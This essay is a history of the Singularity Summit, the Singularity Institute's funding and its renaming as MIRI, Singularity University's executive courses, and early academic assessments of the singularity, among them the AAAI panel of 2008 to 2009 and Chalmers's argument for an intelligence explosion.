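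The press release, forwarded to the SL4 list in Yudkowsky's *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), named Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program as the host. There were six co-sponsors: the institute, Kurzweil's website, Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, a biotechnology company, a design studio and a student transhumanist club that two freshmen had started in 2004. When Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* described the institute as the main force behind the meeting, the institute's director, Tyler Emerson, replied that this was only partly accurate and that the Summit was a Stanford event. He had good reason to insist on this, because the university was far more prestigious than the institute in 2006. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, an archive of the talks, now lists the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders.

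The press release listed questions for nine of the speakers. Kurzweil would discuss whether the singularity would come gradually or suddenly, and how people would stay in control. Yudkowsky would ask how to shape the intelligence explosion for the benefit of humanity. Only Kurzweil made a forecast, predicting that civilisation would be billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s. Todd Davies of the Symbolic Systems Program was more neutral, saying that some people worked to hasten the singularity while others thought it unlikely or dangerous.

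The programme included open critics. Bill McKibben, whose book *Enough* had made him a prominent opponent of re-engineering human beings, spoke from Maine and appeared on stage as a life-size 3D image. Hofstadter explained his doubts in person, and *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a post on the blog Science and Reason, described his talk as just as interesting as Kurzweil's. Sebastian Thrun, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, said little about the singularity and mostly described Stanley, the driverless car that his team had used to win a desert race the year before. Many of the scientists at later Summits also kept to their own work.

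### From a free day to a paid weekend

From 2007 the Summit lasted two days in most years, and from 2009 it alternated between New York and San Francisco. *SIAI*, the outside analysis of the institute's tax filings, dates the first registration fees and sponsorships to 2008, although the filings show some income from the Summit in 2007. A weekend ticket to the 2009 Summit in New York cost $498. *Machine Intelligence* (Myers, 2009), a Forbes article, reported more than 800 attendees, while Maisonneuve reported more than 900. MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) described the price as "still only $635" and about to rise again.

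| Date | Place | Attendance | Ticket | Speakers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford | Full, about 1,800 seats | Free | Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Bostrom, McKibben |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco | – | – | Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig |
| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | – | Paid | Kurzweil, Vinge, John Horgan |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | Over 800 | $498 | Kurzweil, David Chalmers, Stephen Wolfram |
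| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | Reportedly the largest so far | – | Kurzweil, Demis Hassabis, James Randi |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | – | – | Kurzweil, Jaan Tallinn, Christof Koch |
| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | – | $635 in early August | Kurzweil, Vinge, Daniel Kahneman |

Kurzweil spoke at all seven Summits. The other talks covered more varied subjects each year. By 2012 the speakers included the psychologist Steven Pinker on the history of violence, Carl Zimmer on viruses and Temple Grandin on how people think differently. *The Singularity Wars*, an essay by a supporter of the institute, complains that the Summit was always "off-topic" because speakers talked about whatever advanced ideas interested them.

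Enthusiasts also held spin-off Summits in Melbourne in 2010, 2011 and 2012, where the speakers included Chalmers and Hutter. Dmitry Itskov, a Russian media entrepreneur, presented his "Immortality 2045" project at the New York Summit of 2011. He proposed to move people into artificial bodies in stages, starting with robots controlled by thought, then a body for a living brain, then an artificial brain and, by 2045, a hologram-like body. Itskov then organised a congress, Global Future 2045, which met in Moscow in February 2012 and in New York in June 2013, where Kurzweil spoke. Itskov had adopted Kurzweil's date and his hope of escaping death, but he planned to achieve immortality through a scheduled engineering project instead of expecting it to result from general progress.

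### What the Summit earned

The 2007 Summit cost the institute $101,577, about as much as its entire yearly income a few years earlier. In 2010 the conference made a small profit, its first. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recorded in his interview notes that staff told him the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive" (Karnofsky, 2011).

The table takes the 2009 gross receipts from those notes and the later figures from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a digest of the tax filings. Nearly all the programme income up to 2012 probably came from the Summit, since *SIAI* found no other source of it in the earlier filings.

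| Year | Total income | Gifts | Programme income | Sales of assets | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $631,794 | – | – | – | – |
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $0 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $0 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,324 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $365,806 | $702,093 |

These sums are lower than full-price ticket sales would have produced. MIRI's archive gives the usual attendance as over 800. At $635 each, 800 tickets would have brought in $508,000 in 2012, but the institute's programme income that year equals only about 465 tickets at that price, so many people must have paid much less or nothing. Early buyers got a lower price, and speakers and volunteers presumably came free.

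A theft threatened the institute's finances during this growth. In November 2009 Amy Willey, an intern who had started that September, discovered that a former contractor had embezzled money. The institute reported losing $118,803, almost a fifth of the year's receipts, and pressed criminal charges. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it later recovered some of the money. Willey became chief operating officer in 2010 and produced the last three Summits that the institute owned.

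### Thiel, Tallinn and the other donors

Gifts made up at least 60 per cent of the institute's income in every year from 2010 to 2013, and a few people gave most of the money. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. *SIAI* admits that it was wrong to expect many small donors. Yudkowsky had guessed more accurately in 2000 that the money would come from Silicon Valley millionaires.

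Thiel's support began with the matching offer of December 2005, and he joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006. In May 2007, according to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, he put up $200,000, half of a $400,000 matching fund. The gift recorded for that year is only $125,000, perhaps because part of the pledge went unused or he paid it later. Staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that Thiel had provided $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 they had raised over the past year. That would be at least a third of the total, but it is only a little over a quarter of the higher income that the tax filing later showed for 2010. Live Forever Club puts the Thiel Foundation's total gifts at more than $1,627,000, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the foundation among the few donors who have given at least $500,000.

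Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, came to the institute a few years later. Its staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days searching the Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal of its ideas, and had started to donate after he found none. In the winter of 2010–11, he and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched gifts of up to $125,000. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits Tallinn with $1,631,447 in total, including matching funds and many gifts made after 2013.

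It is hard to show that the Summit recruited either man. Thiel was already a donor when the first one took place, and Tallinn, in the staff's account, was persuaded by arguments he had tested in private. The conference may have been more useful for showing other rich people that Thiel took the subject seriously. He spoke at several Summits, and Fight Aging! wrote in 2006 that his backing had enormous cachet "in monied circles", where he was considered a good judge of technology's direction. At lunch in New York in 2009, Myers met two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London for the weekend because they considered the singularity vital to their long-term investments. Thiel told that year's audience that the singularity was the most important economic, political and technological question to answer. He argued that all credit is a claim on future growth, so a severe credit crisis means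 that people were wrong about the future.

The institute found most of its researchers and volunteers in other ways. In 2009 Yudkowsky started Less Wrong, a website about rational thinking, and the institute launched a Visiting Fellows programme in which young people lived and worked with its staff for weeks or months. Many fellows had discovered the institute through Less Wrong. Michael Vassar, the institute's president from 2009, set up the programme with Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) credits the programme with creating the institute's local community in the Bay Area. The programme cost about $15,000 a month, and staff told Karnofsky that it had almost paid for itself in donations.

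Yudkowsky's online novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* was also effective at attracting supporters. According to the *Timeline*, at least four major donors in 2013 had first heard of the institute through it. So had Ethan Dickinson, a volunteer who transcribed talks from the 2012 Summit and was moved to tears by one of them. His case suggests that the Summit was good at strengthening the commitment of people who were already interested. The Summit's most consequential introduction was probably in 2010, when the founders of the AI company DeepMind were introduced to Thiel.

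### What the famous speakers lent it

*The Singularity Wars* describes the Summit as the institute's "premier PR mechanism", because well-known scientists who appeared on stage gave "tacit endorsement" to its seriousness, if not to its views. Speakers did not have to believe in a singularity to lend this support. Brooks, a leading roboticist, called his 2007 talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", and in 2008 the science writer John Horgan debated Kurzweil. In later years, Randi, a magician known for exposing psychics, asked whether there is such a thing as scientific consensus, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke on "AI and the Barrier of Meaning". Critics may have helped the conference's reputation more than believers did, because inviting them made it look more like a scientific conference than a rally.

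The prestige of the Summit's speakers was less convincing to people who looked closely at the institute. Donors had asked GiveWell for its opinion of the institute so often that Karnofsky wrote about it in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). When he interviewed the staff the next year, he accepted several of their most controversial premises, including that an AI with bad goals could threaten human survival. But he pointed out that few of the many impressive people who spoke at the Summit explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. He wanted to see achievements of the institute's own, such as patents or commercially useful inventions. The staff replied that Thiel and Tallinn did endorse them, and that publishing general advances in AI might be dangerous.

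Myers also quoted Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had not attended, as saying that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity. Rabkin was only one student, but his remark is a reason to doubt that the whole field was discussing it, as the guest list might suggest.

Some supporters disliked the arrangement for the opposite reason. After the sale, a commenter on *The Singularity Wars* wrote that it had been bizarre to give stage time to people who did not really agree with the institute.

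### Two messages on one stage

The Summits included the disagreement with Kurzweil from early on. Yudkowsky gave two talks at the 2007 Summit, one on the three schools of thought and the other titled "The Challenge of Friendly AI". Kurzweil also took part in a dialogue there with Yudkowsky, James Hughes and Christine Peterson. An audience that had come for Kurzweil could therefore hear that his forecasts and the intelligence explosion were different claims, and that a good outcome was an unsolved technical problem.

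In New York two years later, the speakers differed in mood, and the cheerful talks were the popular ones, going by one reporter's impressions. Kurzweil walked on to what Myers called "wild applause" and looked forward to brain implants that would extend people's memory and sharpen their senses. Vassar, who was running the event, predicted that people living after the singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish are in today's world". The crowd also loved a talk on driverless cars by Brad Templeton, who promised that robots won't drink and drive.

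Not all of the institute's staff shared its fears. Ben Goertzel, then its director of research, told Maisonneuve in a hallway at the Summit that people would probably become like ants or pigs, which still exist but are no longer the most interesting creatures on the planet. He added that, if necessary, he would not hesitate to annihilate himself in favour of "some amazing superbeing". This view is much closer to what Yudkowsky had written in January 2000 than to the case for Friendly AI.

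At the last Summit the institute owned, Kurzweil spoke on "How to Create a Mind", and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, spoke on how people predict AI. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had examined 95 predictions, dating back to the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported that experts did no better than anyone else and that forecasts tended to place AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made. Kurzweil's date of 2029, then 17 years away, fitted this pattern, though he had kept to the same date for years. The institute later added a warning to its summary of the findings in MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), saying that an error in the dataset had affected them. They are therefore weak evidence against Kurzweil or anyone else.

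Kurzweil and the institute were less closely allied than the programme suggested. He was officially on its board for several years, but a commenter on *The Singularity Wars* who had read the minutes believed that, because of a misunderstanding with Emerson, Kurzweil did not know for most of that time that he was a director. The commenter had joined later and had no first-hand knowledge.

By 2009 the Summit had begun to attract the kind of opposition that established movements have. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had spoken at the 2007 meeting, addressed a rival session in the back room of a Manhattan bar on the weekend of the 2009 Summit. He objected that singularitarians disliked the body and the messiness of politics, and he argued that "software is political". Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist who had written that he did not believe in the singularity, flew in from Italy to make "a political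 statement" of support because he was tired of hearing people demonise his friends. His trip is good evidence that the group had a shared identity, which the singularity's readers had lacked in 1993.

### The sale and the new name

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, the Singularity Institute's brand and the web address singularity.org. Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis had founded the company in 2008 to teach business leaders about fast-moving technologies. The institute agreed to find a new name and to remain a co-producer of the Summit in some later years.

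Singularity University wanted to add the conference to its courses and expand it to cover all its subjects, including energy, medicine and entrepreneurship. Rob Nail, its chief executive, called the Summit a valuable asset for its educational content and global network. The institute sold the Summit because it no longer needed a conference of this kind. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director since 2011, said in the joint announcement that the word "singularity" had broadened in meaning since 2000, and that the money would help the institute hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

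In the newsletter to supporters, he wrote that the institute had spent twelve years largely on "movement-building", through the Summit, Less Wrong and other programmes. He said it now had enough supporters, and enough qualified researchers willing to work for it if it could pay them, and summed this up as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for a team working on Friendly AI. The institute had already handed its training in rational thinking to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. In November it had tried out the new approach by bringing four people together for a week to work on a mathematical problem. The four estimated that their result was worth one to three papers.

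There were practical reasons too. The institute had lost its president, Vassar, who left to start a medical research company, and the Summit's organiser, Willey, who moved to Michigan with her husband. People also confused the institute with the university. According to *The Singularity Wars*, the university's graduates said "I was at Singularity last week", using the name as one would use "Harvard", and Yudkowsky called what the university did "technoyay". The essay concluded that "singularity" now meant accelerating technology in general and that it was time to stop using the term.

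Neither announcement gave a price. The institute's filings show nothing from asset sales in 2010 or 2011, $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013. Much of this probably came from the Summit and the name, but some may have come from other sales, so the $698,130 total is at best a rough upper limit on what the institute received for both in those two years.

The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. When it tested possible names, researchers said they would feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". MIRI therefore chose a very general name, and considered it an advantage that the name did not describe its work in detail. Twelve years earlier Yudkowsky had wanted members who would openly call themselves singularitarians, but by 2013 the word was putting off the mathematicians he needed.

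Donations to the institute rose by almost a third in 2013, after it gave up the conference, while its programme income fell to $1,203. Its spending fell by nearly half, partly because it no longer ran a conference or a training programme, and its payroll shrank from about $428,000 to $301,000. It ended the year with a surplus of more than $1 million. Although the institute was turning to research, it had not yet spent most of the money for new researchers.

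## Singularity University and the sale of courses, 2008 to 2026

Singularity University had been selling courses for three years when it bought the Summit. Kurzweil's co-founder, Peter Diamandis, had degrees in medicine and aerospace engineering and ran the X Prize Foundation, which offers large cash prizes for inventions such as a private spacecraft. He read *The Singularity Is Near* while trekking in Chile. According to Singularity University's *Who founded Singularity?*, he then proposed over dinner a new university to prepare leaders for rapid technological change. In his twenties, Diamandis had helped create the International Space University, which SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* names as the model for the new one.

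### The founding at NASA Ames

Singularity University's founding meeting took place on 20 September 2008 in a conference room at NASA's Ames Research Center, about a mile from Google's headquarters. The technology writer Nicholas Carr described it on his blog, Rough Type. The speakers included Kurzweil, the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey and Google's co-founder Larry Page. One of Carr's readers summed up the guest list as "big grant makers and big grant seekers". The organisers asked everyone to keep the meeting secret, and an IBM researcher's short account of it soon disappeared from his website.

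*SU General Briefing* (Ismail, 2012) reports that Page told the meeting that 99.99999 per cent of people are not working on anything that can change the world, which, taken literally, leaves about 700 who are. He wanted somebody to train the rest. Diamandis said the university would teach leaders to understand, help develop and guide "exponentially advancing technologies" for the benefit of humanity. His mission statement did not mention superintelligence or the singularity.

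Kurzweil announced the university at the TED conference in California in February 2009. NASA (2009) published a press release naming ten fields of study, including energy, finance, law and space. One field combined AI, robotics and cognitive computing. The release listed Pete Worden, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center, as a founder. NASA later added a clarification that Worden had only hosted the founding conference and offered advice, and that no NASA employee had a financial interest in the project. The university, a private organization that later became a company, rented its site from NASA, and the address gave it some of the agency's authority.

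Google was a founding sponsor of Singularity University. The design software company Autodesk and the phone company Nokia became "corporate founders" in 2010. By December 2012 the university listed twelve corporate partners, including Cisco, General Electric and the biotechnology company Genentech.

### A summer spent on grand challenges

The first summer programme lasted nine weeks and had 40 students. Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp* (2009) describes the university as sounding "a little cultish" but the students as "stunningly sane". Within two years, 2,400 people were applying for 80 places on a ten-week version that cost $25,000.

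Students worked on "grand challenges" such as hunger, disease and dirty water. They had to think of a project that could improve the lives of a billion people. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the university had four new super PACs, American political committees that can raise unlimited sums, and that one used the billion figure in its name, "10^9+".

Several companies came out of the programme. Wikipedia's *Singularity University* lists Made In Space, which developed a 3D printer for use in space; Matternet, which set out to deliver goods by drone where there are no good roads; and the car-sharing service Getaround. These businesses have real products, but none has come near a billion customers. It is hard to say how much the teaching contributed, because the university had thirty applicants for every place and could pick people who might well have started companies anyway.

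### What executives paid for

The university had planned short courses for managers from the start, and they soon brought in more money per day than the summer programme.

| Course | Length | Fee | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer programme, about 2011 | 10 weeks | $25,000 | 80 |
| Los Angeles course, 2012 | 3 days | $5,000 | About 50 |
| Executive course, second half of the 2010s | 1 week | $14,000 | 98 |
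| Executive course, April 2026 | 5 days | $15,900 | About 100 on average |

In 2012 a summer student at Singularity University paid about $360 a day, and an executive on its Los Angeles course paid nearly $1,700 a day. The Los Angeles figures come from the Mail & Guardian's *Meet the people who are building our future* (2012), a reprint of an article in the British Guardian. Its reporter sat in a chair meant for the actor Ashton Kutcher and shared a table with the second-richest man in Mexico. They had a morning to think about how to feed seven billion people. Another course cost $12,000, and KQED's *Cutting Edge Technology Taught at Singular University* reported that computer hackers, Defense Department officials and Fortune 500 executives were in the same classroom.

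The Daily Beast's *Singularity University the Harvard of Silicon Valley is planning for a robot* describes the $14,000 course. Diamandis showed 98 executives from 44 countries graphs of Moore's law and repeated Kurzweil's point about linear thinking. To see the lesson for a business, suppose a new product has 0.1 per cent of a market and doubles its share every year. After three years it has 0.8 per cent, and the established companies ignore it. After six years it has 6.4 per cent, and after nine years 51 per cent.

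This is a useful warning, but most products with 0.1 per cent of a market never double nine times, and a manager cannot tell from the curve which ones will. Kurzweil had used such curves to time particular products, but Diamandis made a much more general prediction, telling his audience that "everyone's core business will eventually go to zero". When they asked how to stay relevant, he advised them to bring in half a dozen 23-year-olds. Several of them were also interested in a clinic he mentioned being involved with, which charged $25,000 for eight hours of personalised medical care.

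### One day of the course

Singularity University's *April 2026 Cohort* includes a sample agenda from an earlier course. On the first day, participants register at 9:00 and hear a welcome talk at 10:30. "Intro to Exponentials" starts at 11:55 and runs until an 80-minute networking lunch. At 2:20 a speaker describes how she tackled one of the world's toughest problems. An introduction to AI follows at 3:10 and a talk on programming living cells at 4:50. The last session, at 5:55, is a conversation with the entrepreneur Naveen Jain about "Mindsets & Moonshots". Dinner, drinks and more networking follow.

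The general law therefore comes first, and AI and biology follow as two examples of it. Five sessions over the five days have AI in their titles: an introduction, a workshop on inclusive automated decisions, and sessions on government policy, the experience of building AI, and what people should learn when AI has all the answers. No title refers to superintelligence or to losing control of it. Participants may still discuss these subjects, and one of the experts for April 2026, Nell Watson, co-wrote a book on making AI agents safer.

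Earlier speakers did talk about danger, but mostly of other kinds. In Los Angeles, the former astronaut Dan Barry showed videos of military robots and said that making them autonomous might end in "Terminator". The geneticist Craig Venter worried about schoolchildren making the Ebola virus. At the $14,000 course, Diamandis predicted mass unemployment but thought governments could deal with it by redistributing wealth. He expected a world of "super-haves and haves" in which the rich own space yachts and nobody is poor. Although the Daily Beast reported that he and Kurzweil took seriously the possibility of machines destroying humanity, an executive could attend a week of such lectures and come away thinking that the main risk of AI was to his company.

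### Hype or a good week?

David Gelles of the Financial Times, who visited the university before its first class, called it a "pseudo-academic institution" meant to make its founders' most extreme ideas respectable in *A crash course in emerging technologies* (2009). The Center for Genetics and Society's *Capitalism 1, Transhumanism 0* described it as "a corporate networking and seminar operation". In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2015), presented at an event held by the university's Dutch branch, the blogger Nikola Danaylov argued that Singularity University was neither a university nor about the singularity. Rob Nail, who ran the university, phoned Danaylov and told him that some of his points were good and some were bad, but did not say which ones.

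Danaylov was right on the facts. The university gives no degrees and is not accredited, and its agenda covers new technology in general. But people who want a week of lectures on new technology may not mind. Simon Levene, a venture capitalist who paid $5,000 for the three days in Los Angeles, thought he had probably already learned more there than in his Harvard MBA. He also thought the speakers were "glossing over" serious ethical and regulatory questions. The company reports that more than 92 per cent of participants say its executive course helped them develop personally or professionally, and that more than 80 per cent could apply what they learned at work.

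These are the company's own figures, and they include no comparison with similar businesses that sent nobody. More than 70 per cent also said their favourite part was meeting the other participants. This supports the description of the course as a networking operation, although the course could easily be worth $15,900 to someone who finds an investor or a customer there.

The charge of hype fits some of the forecasts better than the course as a whole. Diamandis said at the $14,000 course that self-driving cars would eliminate all driving deaths within a decade. Most of that decade has passed, and road crashes still kill more than a million people a year. But in 2012 Sebastian Thrun, who then led Google's driverless car project, predicted that AI's abilities would become indistinguishable from human ones within five to twenty years. His forecast sounded wilder at the time but has held up much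 better. Customers heard both kinds of forecast made with the same confidence and had little way to tell them apart.

### From charity to company

The university began as a non-profit. In 2012 its leaders considered turning it into a benefit corporation, a type of company that pursues a public benefit as well as profit, and Higher Ed Dive reported that state records already showed a new company called Singularity Education Group. That company took over the university's name in 2013. In November 2012 the university bought Singularity Hub, a science and technology news site started in 2008, and three weeks later it bought the Singularity Summit.

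WestRiver Group, an investment firm, has been Singularity University's lead investor since 2016. In February 2018 the university announced a further investment of $32 million, with Boeing among the leading investors. Within days, Bloomberg Businessweek published an investigation which reported that the university had lost a Google grant of $1.5 million a year. The investigation also reported several allegations of misconduct, including that a teacher had sexually harassed a student.

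In *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, Nail (2018) replied that Google had reduced its support, and 14 staff had lost their jobs, because Singularity University had already decided to postpone and redesign the summer programme. He said Google still supported another of the company's projects. He also wrote that many of the accusations concerned the earlier non-profit and people who had since left, and that outside audits had repeatedly found the company's employment practices compliant. Nail disputed the order of events and the reasons for them, but he confirmed the cut in Google's funding and the dismissals.

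The grant was worth only a little more than the fees from one executive course, which come to $1.37 million for 98 people at $14,000 each. A company with investors had good reason to concentrate on executives rather than on the postponed programme, which was for students who wanted to solve grand challenges.

In November 2019 Nail left after eight years, and the executive chairman told the faculty to expect more job cuts, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*. The company left the NASA site the same year. In February 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that a Singularity University group led by Diamandis had held a mostly maskless event in Santa Monica despite a local stay-at-home order, and that many attendees had caught Covid-19.

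### The brand in 2026

The company now describes itself as "the leader" in teaching people to use exponential technologies. Its president since 2023, Aaron Vaccaro, came from its lead investor and is still an operating partner there, according to Singularity University's *Aaron Vaccaro*. Since the $14,000 course, the fee for the main executive course has risen by less than US inflation. In August 2025 the company began selling online courses from $449, starting with a 15-hour introduction by Diamandis (Singularity University, 2025). The company said in its announcement that it had "inspired" more than 200,000 leaders, while its page for the April 2026 course offers membership of a network of more than 10,000. The larger number probably includes people who only heard a talk.

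Partners in other countries also pay to use, or at least trade under, the name.

The South African one held its eighth Singularity Summit in Johannesburg in October 2026, with the insurer Old Mutual as its main sponsor. *Singularity Summit Returns to inspire Africa’s future this October* (2026), a promotional article in the Mail & Guardian, listed a programme that included AI, 3D printing, digital identity, cryptocurrency and a specialist in endurance breathing. Celiwe Ross of Old Mutual said the event was a chance to argue for technology that "enhances rather than replaces human capability". This view keeps the promise of a benign outcome but leaves out Kurzweil's most difficult premise, that people would keep up with AI by merging with it. Old Mutual instead proposed to help its employees by building their confidence and skills.

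The organisers counted more than 2,000 people at the 2025 meeting and over 1,500 in 2026. In Mail & Guardian's *7 things I learned at our eighth Singularity South Africa Summit* (2026), one of them reported "an overwhelming sense of collective optimism" at the 2026 meeting. A speaker had asked what people would build if intelligence were almost free. The practical advice was more modest, which was to choose one problem that matters, use AI on it and measure what improves. The South African partner also sells companies a programme on adopting AI, which according to TechSmart runs in four stages from July 2026 to June 2027.

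## Journals, academic meetings and the scholarly reception, 1998 to 2017

Academics wrote very little about the singularity during the Singularity Institute's first decade. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher known for his work on consciousness, pointed out in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) that people discussed it on Internet forums, in popular books and at events such as the Summit. He suspected that academics found the idea too speculative, and he thought this a shame. Some journals and conferences covered the subject by then, but people who already sympathised with it had founded several of them.

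### Outlets founded by sympathisers

The World Transhumanist Association's Journal of Transhumanism began in 1998. It was peer-reviewed, but its publisher existed to promote transhumanism. The first volume included a paper by Moravec on when computer hardware would match the human brain. The journal later took the more neutral name Journal of Evolution and Technology. In 2002 it published Bostrom's "Existential Risks", which listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the events that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers still cite that paper, but publication in the journal did not show that anyone outside transhumanism took the subject seriously.

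Ben Goertzel and his colleagues held the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the University of Memphis in March 2008. Most AI researchers then worked on narrow tasks such as recognising speech, and the organisers wanted to return to the field's original aim of building a machine with general intelligence. Speakers mostly presented designs and theories for such machines, and many did not mention a singularity. The Journal of Artificial General Intelligence followed in 2009. Hutter thought the belief that human-level machines would arrive within a lifetime had helped set off the excitement about the singularity, but he found it hard to tell cause from effect.

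### The engineers' magazine

IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of an international engineering society, published a special report on the singularity in June 2008. Vinge contributed, as did doubters such as Horgan and Brooks. Magazine editors commission articles without sending them for peer review, so the report showed interest in the idea but not scholarly approval of it.

Robin Hanson made an economic argument that did not depend on Kurzweil's graphs. In Hutter's summary, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thought superhuman machines might cause another jump in growth, after which the economy would double every month or even every week. The farming jump was about 280-fold and the industrial one 60-fold. A third jump of either size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to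 about three weeks or three months. Two earlier jumps are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that growth rates can change enormously.

### The AAAI panel, 2008 to 2009

The most authoritative early assessment came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society of AI researchers. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. According to AAAI, the panel was to consider when machines might match or surpass human abilities, whether people might lose control of them, and what researchers could do beforehand to improve the outcome. The brief named Good and Vinge.

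Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its 25 members included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and Sebastian Thrun, who had spoken at the first Summit. None of the members came from the Singularity Institute. Nineteen of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the safety of genetic engineering in 1975. The chairs chose the place partly because of this association, but they said the two cases were very different. The biologists had needed to respond urgently to new discoveries, while AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

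Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They named Kurzweil as the best-known source of the utopian view. The panel's first subgroup suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Some members still wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and work out how likely it was. The panel also wanted more research on checking how complex systems will behave. Six members presented highlights of the study at a conference in Pasadena that July, according to the IJCAI (2009) programme.

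The panel is good evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009, but it offered little that others could dispute. The chairs' report recommends sharing the scientists' reasons for comfort but does not give them. It also contains no dates or probabilities, although AAAI had asked about timing and named one of the three subgroups "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". The report was interim, and AAAI's page on the panel lists no final version.

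Some panelists thought the study was taking place amid a sense of urgency among non-experts, and the chairs cited Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and its forthcoming film as examples. About five years later, in the talk *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. By the time of the talk, a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced that long-running Stanford project back to the panel, so the panel was more influential as a model for later studies than for its conclusion.

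### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers had come across the idea of an intelligence explosion as a student, and an invitation to the 2009 Summit prompted him to work on it again. His article appeared the next year in the Journal of Consciousness Studies. Hutter called it the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal.

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

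1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

It follows that there will be AI++ within a few centuries. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A defeater might be a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, or a decision not to go ahead.

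Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so he could set aside whether such a machine would really understand anything or be conscious.

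Chalmers's second premise depends on how people create the first AI, because some methods are easier to improve than others. A better learning algorithm, for example, should yield a more intelligent machine. His example of a method that is hard to improve was human reproduction, since getting better at conceiving children does not make them more intelligent. Simulating a brain more accurately would not make it more intelligent either, but he thought a simulated brain would still help researchers find a method they could improve.

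The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. It requires what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. If the gains shrink with each generation, intelligence may level off, and Good had given no reason why the gains would not shrink.

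Chalmers defended the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Their abilities differed fairly little, but Turing helped to invent the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. The comparison makes it plausible that a little more intelligence can have large effects. It does not show that the effects stay large at every later step, after the easier improvements have been made.

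He also restated the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. This version needs only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others people care about, such as doing science. He summed this up as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". An explosion in programming ability might therefore bring better science without more wisdom or happiness.

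Chalmers thought that if anything prevented a singularity, it would most likely be a decision by people, or by the machines, not to continue. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. Vinge had made the same argument about competition.

### The argument without Kurzweil's dates

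Chalmers's argument does not rely on an exponential curve. He thought software was a greater obstacle than hardware, so hardware trends were a poor guide to timing. He also thought most neuroscientists considered Kurzweil's dates for simulating a brain too optimistic. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI before 2040, but put its chance before 2100 at more than one-half. A reader who rejected Kurzweil's predictions for 2029 and 2045 would therefore still have to explain which of Chalmers's three premises was false.

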